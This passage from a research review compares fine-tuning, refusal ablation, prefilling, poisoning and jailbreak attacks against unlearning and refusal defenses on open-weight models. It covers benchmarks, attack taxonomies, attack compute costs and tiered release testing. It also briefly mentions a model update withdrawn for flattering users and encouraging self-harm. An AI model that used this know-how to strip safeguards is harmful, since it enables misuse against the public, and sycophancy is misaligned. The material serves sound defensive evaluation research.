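On 64 of the 65 models, the better of the two biology fine-tuning attacks raised accuracy at least as much as the best input attack. As a harder test, researchers affiliated with the UK AI Security Institute ran a prompt attack hidden from their coauthors, who built the defended models. Fine-tuning did at least as well as this attack on 60 of the 65 models. Tampering attacks correlated less strongly with it than with the public attacks, although pruning and harmless fine-tuning still predicted the hidden attack's results fairly well.

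Che and colleagues also used the results of a few attacks to predict how well the most effective input attack would work. They held out all the models trained with one unlearning method, fitted the prediction to the rest, and repeated this for each method. When they used four attacks as predictors, allowing some to be tampering attacks raised the correlation between predicted and actual results from 0.77 to 0.83. The gain is modest, but they argue that it understates the value of tampering attacks, because the known input attacks are unusually similar. The two most effective, GCG and AutoPrompt, had a correlation of 0.88, so an evaluator who has run one already knows a lot about the other. Tampering attacks did not help predict the success of the average input attack.

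The predictions worked less well for the Institute's own test of dangerous biological knowledge. The models' scores on that test had a correlation of 0.64 with their WMDP-Bio scores. Once Che and colleagues accounted for that relationship, most tampering attacks on WMDP-Bio gave little information about the Institute's test. A successful attack on one set of questions is therefore weak evidence about other tasks, even within the same subject.

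Fine-tuning does not always set an upper limit on what prompts can do. In the PATCHER experiments, PAIR succeeded more often than fine-tuning against all five models tested with both. The fine-tuning was fairly mild, while PAIR could write a new prompt for each request. Che and colleagues instead used strong fine-tuning and universal prompts. An evaluator who wants a cautious estimate therefore has to make the fine-tuning attack as strong as possible.

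The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends that developers treat testing under adversarial fine-tuning as necessary before releasing a model's weights. Few seem to do so. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* identifies only one frontier open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer reported such tests before release.

### Nine models hardened against jailbreaks

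Unlearning and refusal are different goals, so Che and colleagues repeated the experiment on nine publicly available versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. These included models trained with circuit breaking, LAT and TAR, and an "uncensored" model that complies with almost any request. They used the attacks to seek answers to harmful requests and scored the answers with a StrongREJECT grader.

Every safety-trained model was vulnerable to tampering. Fine-tuning did at least as well as the best of the five input attacks on eight of the nine models. The exception was the uncensored model, which had no safeguards left to remove.

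Three components accounted for 96% of the variation, but nine models can differ in at most eight independent ways, so this is less impressive than it sounds. With so few models, Che and colleagues found no reliable correlation between the tampering attacks and the five input attacks.

They also tried Cascade, a commercial attack from Haize Labs that works over several turns of conversation. Models that were more vulnerable to tampering tended to be more vulnerable to Cascade, but fine-tuning was usually no more successful than Cascade. Fine-tuning therefore gave a cautious estimate of how well ordinary prompt attacks would work, but too low an estimate for Cascade, the strongest one. The estimate for Cascade may have been too low partly because the tampering attacks had only one turn to get an answer.

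### TamperBench and the search for stronger attacks

TamperBench (Hossain et al.) covers more models, with more effort spent on each attack. It doesn't include ordinary jailbreaks, so its results can't give a full transfer ratio. But several of the defenses it tests train on activations, and eight of its nine attacks change the weights, so it does show how well such defenses work against a type of attack they weren't built for.

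The attacks include fine-tuning on harmful examples, on harmful examples translated into French, and on harmless text, as well as three forms of jailbreak-tuning. The ninth alters embeddings while the model is running. For each model and each fine-tuning attack, Hossain and colleagues tried 40 combinations of settings, such as the learning rate and the number of steps (16 to 1,024). They then took the most harmful result among the runs that stayed within the 10% limit on lost MMLU-Pro accuracy.

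Without the limit, the search for the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B produced a model whose MMLU-Pro accuracy had fallen from 59% to 18%. The limit is only a rough filter, however, because the test has just 140 questions, which gives a standard error of about four points for a model that gets 45% of them right.

In the main study, Hossain and colleagues attacked 21 models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights. Every model's worst-case StrongREJECT score exceeded 0.74, on a scale where 1 is the most harmful. Jailbreak-tuning with prompts that set helpfulness against safety was the most effective attack on 14 of the 21, with an average score of 0.84. Fine-tuning on plain harmful examples was nearly as effective, at 0.81 or 0.82. The embedding attack was comparatively weak against models with 7 or 8 billion weights.

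Five of the 21 were defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, released by the developers of the defenses:

- **LAT, circuit breaking and ReFAT.** After the malicious attacks, these models refused about 9% to 13% of harmful requests on average, and the undefended model refused 10%.
- **CRL.** This extension of circuit breaking groups the activations for harmful requests together. Its worst-case score was 0.87, compared with 0.88 for the undefended model, and the two had the same average of 0.85 over the malicious attacks. CRL did help somewhat against harmless fine-tuning, with an average of 0.26 compared with 0.35.
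- **TAR.** The worst-case score was 0.12 lower than the undefended model's, and the model still refused 38% of harmful requests after the malicious attacks. But its MMLU-Pro accuracy before any attack was 18%, compared with about 45% for the undefended model.

The CRL result is close to a direct test of transfer. When Hossain and colleagues checked their implementation of CRL on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it cut GCG's success rate from 15% to 5%. But CRL did not change the average score under malicious tampering, so its transfer ratio is about zero, however we scale the protection against GCG.

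TAR's MMLU-Pro score is low partly because the model often failed to follow instructions, writing out an answer without giving its letter. When an AI judge graded the full answers, accuracy rose to 24%, still far below the other models. The refusals suggest that TAR makes refusing more durable, as well as making the model less competent.

An earlier version of the benchmark gave more favorable results for CRL, then named Triplet. Hossain and colleagues called it "often the most robust and capability-preserving defense". In that version, only 2% of the examples in the jailbreak-tuning attacks were harmful. The later version used only harmful examples, because an attacker who has the weights doesn't need to hide harmful data. This probably explains much of the change, and it shows how easily a defense can look robust when the attack is too weak. In a separate experiment on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct,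 increasing the harmful data from 64 to 3,000 examples raised the best scores from about 0.63 to about 0.7.

A low score can also come from a model giving worse answers rather than from a safeguard. After malicious tampering, the smallest Qwen3 base model averaged 0.76 and the 8-billion-weight version averaged 0.84, but the two refused about equally often. The smaller model's answers were just worse. Larger models were no more resistant. In shorter searches with harmful LoRA fine-tuning, Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93, compared with 0.83 for its 8-billion-weight version.

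### Weaker attacks that some defenses resist

Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defenses themselves to each of three models with 8 billion weights, again with poor results. Booster, CRL and two others left the average score under malicious attacks within 0.04 of the undefended score on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. TAR lowered it from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct but had no effect on the other two models. T-Vaccine (a variant of Vaccine) and CTRL reduced the Llama models' MMLU-Pro accuracy to between 7% and 9%, no better than guessing, and the models still scored 0.70 or more when attacked.

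Some of these defenses were designed for milder attacks, so Hossain and colleagues tried a weaker attack, with at most 64 training steps and 2% harmful data. They tuned each defense's settings against this attack, then searched again for the best attack on the defended model. Tuned Booster lowered the score from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on the base version of Llama-3-8B. A simplified form of TAR, which simulates one training step instead of 64, lowered it from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In five of six cases, tuning also reduced the loss of general ability.

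None of this helped against full-strength LoRA fine-tuning, which reached at least 0.82 against every version of the two defenses. The results are more encouraging for a company that runs a fine-tuning service, because it can limit the number of training steps and remove most of the harmful examples, while an attacker who has downloaded the weights faces neither restriction. A defense like Booster might then protect the company's model against the few harmful examples it misses.

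### Scoring an entire fine-tuning run

Measuring a model only before and after an attack misses how long a safeguard lasted. A model that stays safe for 400 steps is harder to misuse than one that fails after 50, even if both end up in the same state. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, therefore test models every 100 steps during 500 steps of fine-tuning on biology text. At step t, the score is

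S(t) × C(t)

where S is the share of WMDP-Bio questions the model gets wrong and C is its average accuracy on three tests of general ability. A model that gets half of the biology questions wrong and 60% of the general questions right scores 0.30. The final result, called the tamper resistance integral, is in effect the average of this score over the run.

Multiplying at each step prevents a model from getting credit for being safe at one time and capable at another. Suppose S is 0.9 and C is 0.1 for the first half of a run, and the values then swap. The product is 0.09 at every step, but S and C each average 0.5 over the whole run, so multiplying the averages would give 0.25.

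Dahlgren and Muhamed tested 11 models, including three defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. LAT scored 0.321, circuit breaking 0.297, and TAR 0.145 in the paper's table but 0.161 in its text. The undefended model scored 0.316. They conclude that LAT achieved the best balance of the three defenses and beat the undefended model. The difference of 0.005 is too small to support the second claim, since changing the number of examples per training step from 8 to 4 moved the undefended model's score by 0.022. The undefended model was also Llama 3.1, a later release than the Llama 3 model used for the defended versions.

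Another problem with the comparison is that the circuit-breaking model was trained to give incoherent answers to harmful requests, not specifically to forget biology, so a multiple-choice biology test may never trigger its defense. TAR's average value of S was 0.917, which means it answered only about 8% of the biology questions correctly, and its general accuracy was 14.4%. Both scores are below the 25% that guessing would give on four-option questions, apparently because the model often failed to choose an answer at all. Such failures count as safety on the biology test and as incompetence on the others.

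Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini, a small model with no special defense against tampering, had the highest score, 0.358. Dahlgren and Muhamed suggest that its training data, much of it synthetic and chosen for quality, might be responsible. This explanation would fit the results for data filtering, but they did not test it. A model that was never good at biology would also do well on S.

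## What a unified threat taxonomy would need

*TamperBench*, *TamperTest* and the benchmark by Che and colleagues use different attacks, budgets and limits on capability loss, so their results are hard to combine. Combining them would be easier if researchers described attacks in the same way. Existing taxonomies mostly cover attackers' goals and access. To compare defenses across attack surfaces, researchers would also need to record the resources each attack requires, how it affects the model's capabilities, and which attacks nobody has tried.

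### How existing taxonomies sort attacks

The oldest schemes come from work on spam filters and intrusion detectors. *The Security of Machine Learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) classifies attacks by whether the attacker influences the training data or only probes the finished system, whether the aim is to slip something past the system or make it unusable, and whether there is a particular target. Refusal ablation fits the first distinction badly because the attacker changes the finished system without touching the training data.

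*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2018) describes attackers by their goals, knowledge and capabilities. It also recommends plotting a system's performance as attacks get stronger. The curve shows how well a defense withstands one kind of attack at each strength, but it can't show whether the protection transfers to other kinds, because attacks on inputs, weights and training data have no common scale of strength.

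The current NIST taxonomy, by Vassilev and colleagues, has five dimensions: the type of AI system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. For generative models, it lists four capabilities: querying the model, controlling some of the training data, controlling resources such as web pages that the model will read, and controlling the model itself. Changing activations doesn't clearly fit any of them, since "model control" means being able to modify the parameters.

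The NIST taxonomy can represent some combined attacks. It describes backdoors in predictive systems, such as image classifiers, as requiring control of both the training data and the test inputs. Backdoors in language models don't always require both. The trigger for Hu and colleagues' agent backdoor could appear in a user's ordinary request, so the attacker didn't need to control the input. The taxonomy has no term for robustness transfer, and it uses "transferable" for attacks that work on models other than the one they were developed on. It also describes mitigations for each class of attack, but has no field for how well they work against other classes.

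NIST (2026) released a draft of the next edition on November 9, with comments open until December 18. The draft focuses on attacks on AI agents and has a separate index for them, but Vassilev and colleagues keep the same main dimensions.

MITRE ATLAS, a public knowledge base run by the nonprofit MITRE, covers an attack from start to finish. It lists tactics, such as reconnaissance or gaining access to a model, and techniques for carrying out each one. Its case studies describe attacks that chain techniques together, so ATLAS represents combined attacks better than the other schemes. It also links techniques to mitigations, but the links don't show how much protection each mitigation gives.

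Surveys of language-model attacks vary more. *SoK* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) organizes 272 studies of prompt security and lets each attack carry several labels. Its scheme includes fine-tuning and weight edits, so it can describe an attack that combines fine-tuning with a jailbreak. It also treats every result as a measurement of a particular combination of model, attack, defense, set of prompts and judge, which is a good basis for recording a defense's coverage. Its own experiments are limited to single-turn attacks.

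In a different *SoK*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) assign each jailbreak to one of seven types by its main mechanism. They exclude fine-tuning, prefilling and access to the training data, so their scheme can't represent transfer between surfaces. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* covers more surfaces but groups small changes to inputs with data poisoning as "adversarial attacks", so a claim of robustness to adversarial attacks could refer to either.

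### What to record about each attack

A unified taxonomy should first classify attacks by the surface that the attacker changes. For a combined attack, researchers can list the steps in order and describe each one separately. Jailbreak-tuning, for example, is a change to the weights followed by a matching prompt.

Access needs its own field because attackers can make the same change from different positions. A customer of a fine-tuning service and the owner of a downloaded model can both change weights, but only the customer has to get past the service's checks. Anyone who downloads a model can also prefill its answers, while a hosted service may not allow it.

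Timing and persistence affect whether anyone can undo the damage. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* contrasts two OpenAI models. The company withdrew an update to GPT-4o in 2025 after outside evaluators found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model downloaded more than 3 million times a month.

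The next field is the attack's effect on capabilities. An attack can unlock a capability that the model has but has learned not to use, recover one that unlearning has weakened, or supply one that the model never had. This effect can be a better predictor than the attack surface of which attacks a defense will stop. Data filtering leaves little to unlock or recover, so it resists many prompt attacks and some fine-tuning attacks, but it fails against both when they supply the missing information.

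An attack that recovers information from a model can look like one that supplies it, because both end with a correct answer. Deeb and Roger's test can distinguish them by training the model on some of the missing facts and checking whether others come back. If they do, the attack has recovered information that was still in the weights. If the model knows only the facts it was just taught, the attacker supplied them.

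Researchers should also state how much general ability an attack is allowed to destroy, and how much the defense has already destroyed. Otherwise they may count a broken model as a successful attack or a successful defense. Similarly, Hong and colleagues found that a low success rate for prompt attacks can mean that the model couldn't carry out a disguised request, not that it was safer.

The attacker's knowledge of the defense also matters. Vassilev and colleagues treat adaptive attacks, which take the defense into account, as a kind of white-box attack, in which the attacker knows everything about the system. It would be better to record access and knowledge separately. Someone can have a model's weights without knowing how the developer hardened the model, and someone with only a chat window can read the paper that describes the defense. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues,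 2026) cites research in which adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against 12 defenses whose developers had reported attack success rates near zero.

Even then, the result can depend on the system prompt. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) kept the model and the jailbreak the same and changed only the system prompt, which gave the model one of five personalities. A prompt that made Llama-2-7B-Chat conscientious raised one attack's success rate from 2% to 58%. On Llama-3.1-8B, another attack's success rate fell from 54% to as low as 2%. Without a jailbreak, none of the personalities made the models comply with harmful requests.

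In 18 of 21 combinations of model and attack, at least one personality made the attack more successful. With five tries, some increases are likely by chance, but chance wouldn't explain a jump of 56 points. A complete record should therefore include the system prompt, along with the judge and the number of attempts.

### Measuring the cost of an attack

Attacker effort is the hardest field to standardize. Researchers count attempts for prompt attacks, training steps for fine-tuning and documents for poisoning, and they measure activation attacks by the length of the change. There is no common unit for comparing an activation change of length 6, 64 training steps and 250 documents.

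We can calculate a transfer ratio without a common unit, because each fall in success rate comes from running the same attack at the same budget with and without the defense. We do need a common unit to know which attack a real attacker would choose.

Ehghaghi and colleagues propose using compute, measured in floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). They borrow the idea from traditional computer security, where a system's "work factor" is the computational effort needed to break it. Running a model with N weights on L tokens takes about 2NL operations, and working backward through it to compute a gradient takes about twice as many.

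For a model with 7 billion weights, writing a 300-token answer takes about 4.2 trillion operations, or 4.2 TFLOPs. One step of GCG tests 128 candidate strings and computes a gradient. If each string and the request total 100 tokens, the step takes about 183 TFLOPs, enough to write more than 40 such answers.

For each attack, they plot the share of requests on which it has succeeded against the average compute spent per request, then find the point where the share reaches 50%. The table shows their results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The template attack picks at random from eight standard disguises.

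| Attack | Success within ten steps (%) | Compute to reach 50% (TFLOPs) |
|---|---|---|
| Templates | 94 | 22.8 |
| PAIR | 97 | 38.9 |
| GCG | 73 | 399.7 |

Templates and PAIR have similar success rates, but PAIR needs 70% more compute to reach a 50% success rate. Measuring compute can also show that a defense's effect depends on the attack. PAIR needed 31.3 TFLOPs to reach 50% on the original Qwen3-4B and 44.8 on a safety-trained version. But GCG never reached 50% on the original model and did reach it on the safety-trained one, using 189 TFLOPs.

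GCG needed 20 times as much compute on the 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model as on the 0.5-billion-weight version, but the larger model uses 14 times as much per token, so most of the difference comes from its size rather than from resistance to the attack. The totals also look too low. The paper's formula includes, for every attempt, the compute an 8-billion-weight judge uses to read about 2,000 tokens. That alone would be 32 TFLOPs, more than the table's total for templates.

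Ehghaghi and colleagues measure only prompt attacks, but the same arithmetic works for fine-tuning, which takes about six operations per weight for each token. Suppose an attacker trains a 7-billion-weight model for five passes over 100 examples of 200 tokens each. That is 100,000 tokens, or 4,200 TFLOPs, which is as much compute as about 108 requests with PAIR at 38.9 TFLOPs each. An attacker with more requests than that would use less compute by fine-tuning, because they only need to do it once. Researchers should therefore report one-time compute separately from compute per request.

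Both attacks cost almost nothing. By this formula, the 10,000-step attack on O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models took about 12.6 million TFLOPs, and Maiwald and colleagues estimate that such a run costs around $50. At that rate, the shorter fine-tuning attack costs about two cents, and a PAIR request costs far less than one cent. Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that defenders should aim to make attacks too expensive for realistic attackers, but almost any attacker could afford these prices.

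Compute is an even worse measure for data poisoning, because the developer pays for training. The attacker's problem is getting text into the training data. Vassilev and colleagues describe how an attacker can do this by buying web domains that appear in a published list of training sources and replacing their contents.

Data and expertise are probably more serious obstacles than compute, but they are harder to measure. A page of unpublished laboratory notes may be more useful to an attacker than a million pages of Wikipedia. Researchers could measure expertise as hours of work by someone with a stated background, but the hours the first attacker needs are a poor predictor of the hours later attackers need. Removing a model's refusals takes some skill, but once someone has shared an "uncensored" copy, others can download it with almost none.

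No single unit measures everything an attack requires. A taxonomy would be more useful if it reported compute, money, data and working time separately, both for the first attacker and for anyone who reuses the result.

### Six attacks in the common scheme

The table classifies six attacks. It leaves out loss of general ability and knowledge of the defense, because these vary from test to test.

| Attack | What changes | Access needed | When, and for how long | Effect on capabilities | Main cost |
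|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak prompt | Input | Sending text | During use, for one conversation | Unlocks | Attempts or writing skill |
| Prefilling | Input | Writing the start of the answer | During use, for one answer | Unlocks | Almost none |
| Refusal ablation | Activations or weights | The weights | During use, or permanently in a saved copy | Unlocks | A little compute and skill, once |
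| Harmful fine-tuning | Weights | The weights or a fine-tuning service | After the developer's training, permanently in that copy | Unlocks, recovers or supplies | Data and compute, once |
| Pretraining poison | Training data | Publishing text that the developer collects | Before release, in every copy | Plants a behavior | Placing the documents |
| Open-book retrieval | Input | Sending text, or using a model that can search | During use, for one conversation | Supplies | Finding the right passage |

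Data filtering protects against jailbreak prompts but not open-book retrieval, although both attacks change the model's input and need similar access. A taxonomy based only on attack surface would not capture this difference.

Refusal ablation has two attack surfaces because an attacker can make the same change through the activations or the weights. Stopping both versions shouldn't count as evidence of transfer, because they are the same attack.

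A threat taxonomy needs more than one row for harmful fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on ten examples of an obedient persona can unlock knowledge already in a model, while fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of biology papers can add new knowledge. Researchers should report these as separate attacks, even when the training method is the same.

To cover pretraining poison, the taxonomy needs a fourth kind of effect, planting a behavior. A model that writes gibberish after a trigger hasn't gained or regained a useful capability. Some poison has more than one effect. For example, a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests both plants a behavior and unlocks a capability. The taxonomy also needs a second entry for each backdoor that describes its trigger, including whether the attacker has to put it in the input.

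### A table of defenses and attacks

Researchers could then report results for different defenses in one table. The example below uses four studies. Each pair of numbers gives the attack success rate, in percent, without and then with the defense. "Not tested" means the study reported no such test, although others may have run one.

| Defense | Tested by | GCG | Prefilling | Changed refusal direction | Harmful fine-tuning | Pretraining poison | Open-book retrieval |
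|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breaking | Zou and colleagues | 44.5 → 2.5 | 84.9 → 3.3 | 91.2 → 8.7 | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Recovery training | Qi and colleagues | 36.5 → 18.4 | 57.0 → 4.5 | Not tested | 88.9 → 55.2 | Not tested | Not tested |
| TAR | Kuo and colleagues | Not tested | 20 → 9 | 99.0 → 83.0 | 76.6 → 50.4 | Not tested | Not tested |
| PATCHER | Its developers | 53.5 → 15.0 | Not tested | Not tested | 56.0 → 18.2 | Not tested | Not tested |

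More than half of the 24 results are missing. Without the last three columns of the table, circuit breaking would look like the best defense by far. Other researchers have since fine-tuned models defended by circuit breaking and found that it gave little or no protection.

The numbers in different rows aren't directly comparable, because the studies used different models and requests. Even within the TAR row, the prefilling result comes from a different judge than the two results to its right. A real table would need to note the judge, the budget and the loss of general ability for each result.

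Showing both success rates is better than marking a defense as effective or ineffective, partly because adding a defense can turn a safe answer into a harmful one, as Hong and colleagues found in some cases. The table should also distinguish "not tested" from "does not apply". For example, refusal ablation does not apply to a model that never learned to refuse.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* has a similar table of what developers disclose. It grades how extensively the technical reports for ten widely downloaded language models cover five kinds of safeguard, from "no mention" to a dedicated section or paper. Of the 50 entries, 43 are "no mention", and six of the other seven concern the selection of training data. Developers may use safeguards that they don't mention.

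### Separate scores for hosted and open-weight models

One can reasonably argue against a single taxonomy, because one that covers both hosted and downloadable models may be needlessly complicated for either. Most users of a hosted chatbot can only send text, and the company can filter that text and close their accounts. People who download a model can attack its inputs, activations and weights without anyone watching. Xu and colleagues exclude fine-tuning and prefilling to study failures that arise from the model's own behavior, which is sensible if users can only send prompts.

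A single score would make the problem worse. Suppose jailbreaks succeed against model A 10% of the time and fine-tuning succeeds 90% of the time, while both succeed against model B 50% of the time. Both models average 50%. But A is much safer as a hosted chatbot, and B is safer as a download, because an attacker will choose whichever attack works best. The relevant number is

risk = highest success rate among the attacks that this attacker can carry out

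For someone limited to prompts, the risk is 10% with A and 50% with B. For someone with the weights, it is 90% with A and 50% with B.

This is a reason to score the two settings separately, but not to describe attacks differently in each. Models can move from one setting to the other when a company releases the weights or someone steals them. Many hosted services also run open-weight models. If researchers describe attacks using the same fields in both settings, they can calculate a new score when the set of attackers changes, without starting again.

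### Tiered testing before an open release

Separate scores also suggest an order for testing a model before releasing its weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* calls for testing models under tampering and for research on staged deployment, in which the developer gradually widens access. It doesn't combine them into a fixed sequence, but a developer could do so in four tiers:

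1. Offer the model through a hosted service, and test it with jailbreaks, prefilling and open-book retrieval, both with and without external filters.
2. Let selected customers fine-tune it on the company's computers, and test it with harmful and harmless training data.
3. Give the weights to trusted outside testers, who try long fine-tuning runs, refusal ablation, pruning, quantization and merging.
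4. Test combinations of these attacks, and release the weights publicly only if the remaining risk is acceptable.

In the second tier, the developer would probably not screen the training data. *Open Technical Problems* points out that such a trial is meant to show how people might misuse the model after release, when nobody will be able to screen anything.

Intermediate forms of release are also possible. A developer could let users run most of a model on their own machines but keep some of its layers on a company server. But attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing layers, and researchers don't yet know how the difficulty of doing this depends on the model's size or the share of it that is hidden. A developer could also release an encrypted model that works only on inputs the developer has encrypted, but current methods can handle only tens of millions of weights.

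Testers can save money by starting with cheap attacks. Che and colleagues found that one training step on harmless biology text undid much of the unlearning for six of eight methods, so testers could reject those models without running a longer attack. They learn much less when a model withstands a cheap attack, because a longer one might still succeed. Testers should also keep some attacks secret, as the UK AI Security Institute did, so that developers can't build superficial safeguards just to pass.

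Someone also has to decide how much risk is acceptable. Vassilev and colleagues make no recommendation, because the answer depends on the organization and the use. A strict limit in the third tier might block every capable model that learned dangerous material in pretraining. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, the best safeguards added after pretraining have withstood only several hundred steps of harmful fine-tuning in outside researchers' tests.
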